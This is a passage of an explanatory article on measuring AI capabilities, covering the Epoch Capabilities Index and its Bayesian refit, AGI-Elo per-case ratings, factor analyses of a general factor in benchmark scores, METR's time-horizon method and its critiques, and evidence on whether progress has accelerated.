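Under the current method, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after rescaling. Scores near 0% or 100% are poor evidence because a small change in the score can correspond to a large change in ECI. On the test with difficulty 150 in the table above, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5. A single question can make that one-point difference on a test with 100 questions. The method still uses all the scores of a model that meets the requirement, including the extreme ones.

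Companies can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of this by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results regardless of how a model does. It also has some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the ECI would understate the gap between these models and the leading ones.

### The Bayesian version

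In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch AI wanted better-justified estimates of uncertainty and direct comparisons between models.

A Bayesian model starts with a wide range of possible values for each unknown number and narrows it using the data. For the ECI, this gives a range of plausible capabilities for each AI model. Epoch AI publishes the average of that range and a 90% interval. The starting assumptions do not include an AI model's release date, its developer or the computing power used to train it, so the method doesn't assume an upward trend.

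The new version also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the noise of benchmark $b$, then

$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

With $\sigma_b = 0.10$, scores typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, but by only 2 points around 99%. The noise shrinks near 0% and 100% because scores can't go beyond those limits. A benchmark with erratic results has a larger $\sigma_b$ and less influence on the capability estimates.

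Uncertainty intervals help compare models with close scores. Suppose two models score 158 and 156, each with a 90% interval of three points in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the first model has about a 78% probability of being ahead, even though the intervals overlap. The two anchor models have no intervals because their values are fixed, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

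Epoch AI refits the whole ECI when it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's published score can change even without new test results for that model. Charts that combine scores copied in different months can therefore show small jumps that don't reflect progress, though these shifts are far smaller than Fable 5.1's drop on the Intelligence Index. The ECI estimates a single capability for each model, whereas *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four.

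### Which domains the main indices omit

Artificial Analysis describes the Intelligence Index as primarily English and text-based, and it tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. The ECI covers somewhat more, including BIG-bench Hard, but both are mainly measures of language models:

| Domain | Intelligence Index, version 5 | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge | Yes | Yes |
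| Coding | Yes | Yes |
| Still images | In some questions | A few tests |
| Games | No | Chess Puzzles, Earthborne Rangers, BALROG, Mystery Game Puzzles |
| Video, music and driving | No | No |

The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out tests that produce Elo ratings. That rule would exclude the listening contests for generated music. A larger obstacle to a common scale is that different domains test different models. A driving planner can't take MMLU, and general-purpose models seldom have results on nuScenes, which leaves few models to link the two kinds of test.

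Putting many benchmarks on one scale disadvantages specialised systems most. Epoch AI warns that they may receive a low score despite being very capable in their own field. Amber Eye, the Slay the Spire engine, could not get a score at all because it can't take four of the benchmarks.

### Rating models against individual test cases

In *AGI-Elo*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied one rating method to six datasets, including some on images and driving. They treated each test case, such as a photo, an exam question or a traffic scene, as an opponent. A model wins the match if it solves the case and loses if it fails. Models play only against test cases, so two models are compared through the cases they both faced.

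Many tests do not have a simple right or wrong answer, so the first step is to convert each result into a match score between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, a correct label scores 1. On the driving test NAVSIM, the match score is the planner's score for the scene, so a fairly good plan might score 0.8.

Every model and test case starts with a rating of 1500 and a large uncertainty. After each match, both ratings change much as they would in chess. A model rated 1900 has an expected score of 91% against a case rated 1500 and 50% against one rated 1900. It therefore loses nearly twice as many points for failing the easier case, other things being equal. The uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate, and later matches change the ratings less.

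The expected score in AGI-Elo follows the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with a fixed slope. The main difference is that AGI-Elo gives a difficulty to each case instead of one to the whole benchmark, so it can show whether a dataset has a few extremely hard cases or many moderately hard ones. ImageNet, MMLU and NAVSIM had long tails of very hard cases, while the hardest cases in COCO were closer in difficulty to the rest.

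On ImageNet, ratings rose from 1586 for AlexNet in 2012 to 2035 for ConvNeXt-Large in 2022. On a photo that AlexNet has an even chance of labelling correctly, ConvNeXt-Large has an expected score of about 93%.

Sun and colleagues then measured how far the best AI system they tested was from mastering each dataset. They subtracted its rating from that of the hardest case:

| Dataset | Best AI system tested | Gap to the hardest case | Expected score on that case |
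|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | 355 | 12% |
| COCO | DINO-L | 387 | 10% |
| MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 287 | 16% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 324 | 13% |
| Waymo (predicting traffic) | IMPACT | 325 | 13% |
| NAVSIM (planning a path) | DiffusionDrive | 233 | 21% |

A system that closed the gap would have an even chance on the hardest case. Sun and colleagues also calculate the gaps for a stricter standard, a 99% expected score on that case, and get about 1,031 to 1,185 points. The formula adds the same 798 points to every gap, so these larger figures add no information about the datasets.

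The human driver in the NAVSIM recordings came within 21 points of the hardest scene, about 212 points above DiffusionDrive. In a scene where DiffusionDrive is expected to score 50%, the driver would be expected to score about 77%. The systems date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer planners have scored higher on NAVSIM, so the gap has probably narrowed.

The gaps also depend heavily on one case per dataset, and that case may be faulty. As with ImageNet-Hard, selecting the hardest photos favours mislabelled ones, so part of the 355-point gap on ImageNet may come from wrong labels.

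The ratings fit the data well. Sun and colleagues grouped cases of similar difficulty and compared each system's predicted and actual average scores. The typical error ranged from 1.7 percentage points on COCO to 6.6 on MMLU. The ratings put the systems in almost the same order as ordinary average scores did, which is unsurprising because nearly every system was tested on every case in its dataset.

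AGI-Elo uses a separate scale for each of its six datasets. ConvNeXt-Large's rating of 2035 on ImageNet and DiffusionDrive's 2040 on NAVSIM are almost equal, but they can't be compared, just as a chess rating can't be compared with a Go rating. Connecting the scales would require participants who took several of the tests. Some language models took both MMLU and LiveCodeBench, but no system in the study both labelled photos and planned a car's path. People could connect the scales, since the same person can label photos, answer exam questions and drive, but the study's only human participant was the driver on NAVSIM.

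## Whether the scores reflect one general ability

A single index such as the ECI makes sense only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. They do in the results collected by Epoch AI, where the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73 (1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated). The correlation is nearly as high between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), as between tests of the same kind (0.79).

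In 1904 Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Their scores on very different mental tests correlated positively, and he proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explained the correlations. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real ability or only a convenient summary of the correlations, and the same dispute now applies to AI.

### Factor analysis on a small table

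Here are five imaginary models and three tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| E | 60 | 50 | 80 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the three scores that captures the most variance (how much the models differ). In this table, the best weights are almost equal, and the sum captures 91% of the variance, so a reader could reconstruct most of the table from that one number for each model. If the tests had nothing in common, this first component and the other two would each capture about a third. The second component, which captures 7%, is the difference between coding and maths. It is positive for A and D and negative for B and E.

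Factor analysis is closely related to this method. It assumes that unobserved abilities cause the scores and that each test adds its own error.

### A shared factor that rose and fell

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 language models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs had scores, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five of MMLU, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond, and the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. One component captured 90% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–60% in people.

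Some of that 90% reflects release dates, because newer models beat older ones on almost everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 6 to 16, spelling, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate, because older pupils do better at all three. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed only how far each model lay above or below the line. The first component still captured 77%, so release dates explain only part of the shared factor.

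Krakauer also split the models into four periods, using the four tests with the most complete results:

| Period | Models | Share captured by one component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that the share peaked while every company was building larger models and training them on more data. In this account, it fell as companies began to specialise by adding extra training on code and developing reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

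The last row is very weak evidence. To see what chance alone can produce, Krakauer shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times. With seven models and four tests, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component of 64% or more, and with only four models chance can produce even larger ones. No second component passed this check in any period with enough data to test.

The earlier fall has better support, but it may have causes other than specialisation. The peak period lasted 13 months and the next one six, so the calendar effect inflates the first figure more. The models in the later period may also have been closer in ability. Suppose ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and each test adds unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 4. Any two tests then correlate at 0.86, and one component of five tests accounts for 89% of the variance. If the spread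 in ability halves, the correlation drops to 0.61 and the share to 69%, although the ability is as general as before.

Krakauer also argues that the shared factor hides specialisation, because most correlations turn negative once it is subtracted, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. When five tests have nearly equal weights, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. The average correlation should then be about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The exceptions are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond remained positively correlated, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that difficult reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills.

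### How much of the factor is model size

Model size could have the same effect as release date. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines this with BIG-bench Hard results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An ordinary factor analysis of the leaderboard results gives one dominant factor, which mostly tracks the number of parameters. Interpreting this factor as reasoning ability could therefore be a mistake, because it may reflect little more than model size.

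The thesis combines two older methods, scaling laws and factor models. Scaling laws predict scores from model size without accounting for measurement error, so luck or faulty questions can be counted as ability. Factor models include this error but leave out size. In the combined version, the structured capabilities model, size influences several abilities, the abilities influence the scores, and every score contains some error. The dominant factor then disappears. The new model fits the data better than the factor model after adjusting for complexity, and it predicts results on unfamiliar tasks more accurately than the scaling-law method.

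This is good evidence that the raw factor mixes size with ability, but a factor that tracks size can still be real. Growing older makes children better at most things, and adding parameters may do the same for language models. Size would then be a cause of general ability rather than a rival explanation for it. The method is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because companies often keep parameter counts secret. Krakauer found them for only 13 of 39 models.

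### Evidence for more than one dimension

One component explains less of the variance when the range of tests is wider. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half the variance. This share is not directly comparable with Krakauer's, partly because Epoch AI estimated many missing scores from those of similar models.

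A second component was on the border of what chance could produce. It gave positive weights to tests in which models operate a computer or do office work, and negative weights to a video test and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-ranked models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. For mathematics and software, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and recalculates a model's capability using only the tests in that domain, according to *Domain-specific ECI*. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general score of 160.

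Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. If a mathematics test and a software test each had a difficulty of 166 and a slope of 0.2, those domain scores would correspond to 69% on the mathematics test and 40% on the software test. The six-point gap between the domain scores is small compared with the 36 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Astra, but it is large enough to change the order of the leaders. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that by November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index.

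Differences of this kind can last for several generations of models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found both tendencies in most Claude releases, although the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The domain scores cannot show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales all of them to rise at the same overall pace.

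The case for several dimensions becomes much stronger once people join the table. Most people can solve the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but can only guess at GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can put both groups in the right order on both tests. The four-axis version of the ECI therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. Its builders named the axes after the tests that depend on them most, and compared the best models of late August 2026 with several groups of people:

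| Axis | Typical tests | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI puzzles | Probably above the average person, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro, paid remote work | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Older question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Unclear, since recent models have not taken these tests |

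The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, so models may compare better now. The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did, which is strong evidence that one dimension is too few when the table includes people. The choice of these particular four axes is less certain. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and repeated runs produced different axes unless the builders added assumptions, such as that experts match or beat generalists at every skill and that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

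Another approach avoids this problem by choosing the abilities in advance. The *ADELE technical blog* describes 18 abilities and a method for rating how much of each a question requires. The list therefore depends on the researchers' judgement rather than on which models are in the sample.

### One ability, or many improved at once?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, one ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all. A company that buys new training data for mathematics, coding and law every year would see its scores in all three rise together, even if progress in one never helped the others.

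Removing the effect of release dates does not establish whether the scores reflect one general ability. Companies with more money and computing power can improve every skill more than their rivals in the same month, and a developer's small, cheap model will usually score lower than its large one on every benchmark. Developers also report many of the same benchmarks, so they have reason to train for the same skills.

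The history of AI includes examples of both worlds. Early large language models learned only to predict ordinary web text, yet they overtook systems built for particular language tasks. AlphaGo, by contrast, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not bring exceptional results in advanced mathematics. The answer matters for forecasts because, if developers must pay for each skill separately, broad progress depends on continued spending on all of them.

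Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared for, although outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Clock reading is fairly close to such a test. The three models compared earlier ranked in the same order on clocks as on university questions with pictures, which is consistent with a shared ability, but all three did far worse on the clocks. Correlations describe the order of the models, so all of them could be poor at a skill even if their scores on it correlated perfectly with their scores on other tests.

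### Does capability have a unit?

Even if one general ability exists, test scores may not measure it in equal steps. A student who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but we can't conclude that the first student is 50% better. The score only counts correct answers, and equal gains in score could reflect very different gains in ability.

The ECI has the same problem, since its equal steps come from the chosen curve and other curves could fit the scores about as well. METR's time horizon measures capability differently, by how long people take to do the tasks at which an AI system succeeds half the time. When the ECI came out, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to four doublings, or a factor of 16. Steady growth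 on the ECI would therefore mean exponential growth in the time horizon, and the test results don't show which scale is the true measure of capability.

Measuring temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol do not expand in exactly the same way, so thermometers filled with each gave slightly different readings between their fixed points. Physicists eventually found a theory that defined temperature independently of any liquid, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones instead of combining them into one number, and comparing samples of models' work side by side to judge how much the models have improved.

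The ECI can rank models and predict their scores even though it has no natural unit. If someone stretched the top of its scale and adjusted the curves to match, every model's expected score on every benchmark would stay the same. In Epoch AI's correlation study, the benchmarks' rank correlations with the ECI ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. This agreement is partly circular because those benchmarks are part of the index, but the low end shows that some tests follow the general score only loosely.

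### Driving, games and music

Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. Their results on games seem to follow the general factor too. In Epoch AI's analysis, the game suite BALROG had a weight of 0.27 on the first component, close to the 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which tests science questions. This links playing games to answering science questions only among systems that do both.

The table would be mostly blank for specialised systems. Amber Eye, for instance, has results at Slay the Spire but no science score. Driving planners have scores on some of the same driving tests, and their similar rankings on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive may reflect a shared driving ability. But the sample is small, and the calendar effect inflates the correlation, as it does for language models.

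There is even less evidence for music. Systems that generate songs have no scores on mathematics or coding tests. Some general-purpose models have been tested on music understanding, but they can answer many of the questions without the audio. A correlation between their scores on these tests and on a language exam could therefore reflect skill with text.

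## Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI model completes half the time. This expresses AI capability in minutes and hours of human work, which are easier to interpret than points on an index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. It describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

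### From timed people to a curve

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

Researchers timed skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of experience, in more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour. They estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human times.

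Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers recorded every run as a success or a failure. For each model, they fitted the curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ is the one in the ECI formula. The ECI infers a test's difficulty from the scores of AI models, whereas here the difficulty comes from human times.

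With a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on METR's tasks, an imaginary model with a horizon of one hour has these success rates:

| Time the task takes people | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Each halving of the task length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8, so it takes 2.3 halvings to go from even odds (50%) to four to one (80%). Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

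A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time on average, but tasks of that length evidently differ a lot in difficulty for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend and the latest estimates

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The best-fitting line gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's estimate together.

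In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time for 2019–2025 stayed at 196 days, METR's most recent figure from the old tasks. For models released since 2023, it fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two early versions of GPT-4. The models had not changed, so the choice of tasks affects the estimates.

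| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the others come from the January release. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, described in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), so the last row may not be exactly comparable with the others. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom, which corresponds to about 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days.

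The January task set can no longer measure the newest models. It had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, it relied mainly on a task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic.

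METR updated the chart in November with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. "A working week" is best treated as approximate, since the lengths of such long tasks are often estimates.

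The update also includes tasks that require judgement, where progress is harder to chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of them useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

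Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons when direct measurements are missing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that one such conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own research work. OpenAI's figure would then be about 12 minutes. The two numbers measure rather different things, because the conversion extends a trend beyond the lengths that METR could measure reliably and OpenAI's internal tasks are messier than METR's. Even so, a difference this large is a good reason not to treat converted horizons as measurements.

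### Nine benchmarks from other domains

In July 2025, METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks to find out whether software was unusual:

| Domain | Best 50% horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | 40–100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driving software | Measured differently | About 0.6 doublings a year |
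| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not estimated |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the rates differed. The horizon took about 20 months to double for Tesla's software, compared with three for one set of mathematics contest questions. Computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than 100 minutes, or only one to two and a half minutes, but they were growing at about the same rate as software horizons and were roughly two years behind. Clumsy tools may explain some of the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. That explanation may not apply to the browser test WebArena, where models also had short horizons.

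METR obtained the human times in several ways:

| Benchmark | Source of the task lengths |
|---|---|
| METR's own tasks | Contractors' successful attempts, with estimates for the rest |
| SWE-bench Verified | Estimates of how long an engineer who knew the code would need |
| OSWorld | Length of human demonstrations, divided by people's 72% success rate |
| WebArena | Times in published records of attempts |
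| Mock AIME (school mathematics contest) | An estimate of how contestants should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
| MATH | One METR researcher timed himself on sample questions |
| Video-MME | Length of the video |

For the mathematics contest, the researcher assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then adjusted the times for how often a strong contestant would fail. The researcher didn't need human times for Tesla's software, because the time between failures already measures its reliability.

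Many leaderboards publish only an overall score, which is not enough to find both the horizon and the slope. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. For example, if half the tasks take people 15 minutes and half take four hours, a model that scores 50% has a horizon of one hour.

The assumed slope matters most when a score is far from 50%. A score of 80% on a set of one-hour tasks implies a horizon of about five hours with a slope of 0.6, but only 2.2 hours with a slope of 1.2. On METR's tasks, the shortcut usually gave estimates within 25% of those from the full calculation. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper, it overstated the best models' progress.

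METR calls each result noisy, both for this reason and because some horizons lie outside the benchmark's range of task lengths, some leaderboards lack the best models, and different entries may use different harnesses. The agreement among the software, mathematics and science benchmarks is stronger evidence than any one of them. But nearly all the data come from tests that are cheap to run and score, where developers can improve their models most easily, so progress on other kinds of work may be slower.

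### When length does not measure difficulty

The method works only if longer tasks are harder for AI, and longer videos are only slightly harder. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, although the model might still fail at a simple question, such as what time a clock shows in the first frame. A question about a long video may need only a few moments from it, and a person can skip to them.

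METR also checked whether irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of video length. It ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Even the length of those parts had little or no relationship with the model's success. METR therefore excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if most models have a slope below 0.25, meaning that doubling the length changes the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28. Price was a similarly poor guide to difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, where o1 did not do significantly worse on the expensive ones.

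METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them separately. A long drive is closer to that set of problems than to a long software project, since how a car handles one junction usually does not affect the next. A 50% success rate would also be too low to be useful on the road. Time between failures is a useful measure of a driving system, but it describes reliability on a stream of short tasks, so Tesla's rate of improvement is not directly comparable with the rate for software.

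### Objections to the software trend

Critics have also questioned the curve, which assumes that doubling the length of a task always makes it harder by the same amount. *How to game the METR plot* calls the choice "a bit suspicious", but expresses uncertainty about how much it matters. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested the assumption by fitting a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

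Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models made most of the easier increase between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the chart probably exaggerates their improvement in that period relative to later progress. METR responds to the related objection that it should not fit an exponential trend to the horizons by pointing out that linear and hyperbolic trends fitted the original data worse. This supports an exponential trend but does not show that equal proportional increases are equally hard to achieve.

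The small number of long tasks is a more serious weakness for recent models. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set, METR had measured human times for only five. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times could affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were more sensitive. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts as evidence of difficulty raised them by 28–47%.

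The doubling time is steadier because a consistent error changes every model's horizon by the same factor. If every task took people half as long as METR thought, all the horizons would halve and the line would keep its slope. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope. For instance, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and recent progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

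The people METR timed also lacked the context that employees have. On a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. AI performance matched the curve's prediction based on the contractors' times but was worse than its prediction based on the maintainers' times. By that ratio, GPT-5's original horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would be about 8 to 27 minutes of a maintainer's work. METR acknowledges this and recommends treating a horizon as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. Lack of context affects the level of the trend line more than its slope, unless context saves proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones.

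Adding ever longer tasks may not keep the measure useful. Cotra, who works at METR, observes that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but they can often split a month-long project. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of almost any size, and a horizon of 1,000 hours would mean little more than one of 100. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long tasks would take a large team instead of one person. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that most real tasks longer than 16 hours are not self-contained, and suggests training AI judges to estimate difficulty so that METR would no longer need to time people.

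## How fast scores are rising and how soon tests wear out

METR's longest tasks were no longer hard enough for the newest models in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can keep running because Epoch AI adds harder tests as models master the old ones. The table lists some of the models that set a record when they came out. The scores come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, except for GPT-6 Astra's, which Lee reports:

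| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 121–130 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | Fixed |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141–144 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | Fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153–157 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159–165 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159–166 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 166 | Not given |

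No model beat GPT-4 for almost a year, and the best score rose by less than four points in the 15 months to June 2024. It then rose by almost 13 points in six months. By late 2026 the best score was 173, according to Epoch AI's page on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 ranked first of 146 models when OpenAI released it in November 2025 and has since fallen to 70th of 247.

### Two descriptions of the speed-up

Epoch AI has described the change of pace in two ways. For an analysis of data up to December 2025, it fitted two straight lines to the 17 models that had set a record since late 2021. The lines had to meet at a single date, and Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates before choosing the one that fitted best, 8 April 2024. In the later analysis, it fitted one line to record-setting reasoning models and another to other record-setting models, and the lines did not have to meet.

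| | Joined lines | Separate lines |
|---|---|---|
| Slower rate, in points a year | 8.3 (90% interval 6–11) | 6 |
| Faster rate, in points a year | 15.5 (90% interval 13–18) | 14 |
| Start of the faster rate | April 2024 (90% interval March 2023 to August 2024) | September 2024, with the first reasoning models |
| Oldest data | December 2021 | March 2023 |

The separate lines allow for a sudden jump. The reasoning line was nearly five points above the other when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview. Joined lines have to show the same gain as a steeper climb that starts earlier, which may be why their break falls five months before those models came out.

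The slower rates differ partly because the joined lines include 2022, when the record was rising quickly from a low level. Few of today's benchmarks have scores for models that old, so the estimates for those models are very uncertain. The 90% interval for Megatron-Turing, a model from January 2022, runs from 94 to 127, which is more than two years of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI advises caution with individual estimates from before 2023.

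The evidence for a break of some kind is fairly good. In 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the joined lines beat a single straight line 90% of the time on one standard criterion and about 80% of the time on another that penalises complexity more. But the only alternative tested was a straight line, so a curve that steepened gradually might have done just as well.

### Eight curves tested on later data

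Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, made that comparison. The researchers used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML V2, in which models write small machine-learning programs. They fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | What it assumes about the rate of progress |
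|---|---|
| Straight line | It never changes |
| Separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Line with at most one break | It changes once, if at all, at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | It grows, but more and more slowly |
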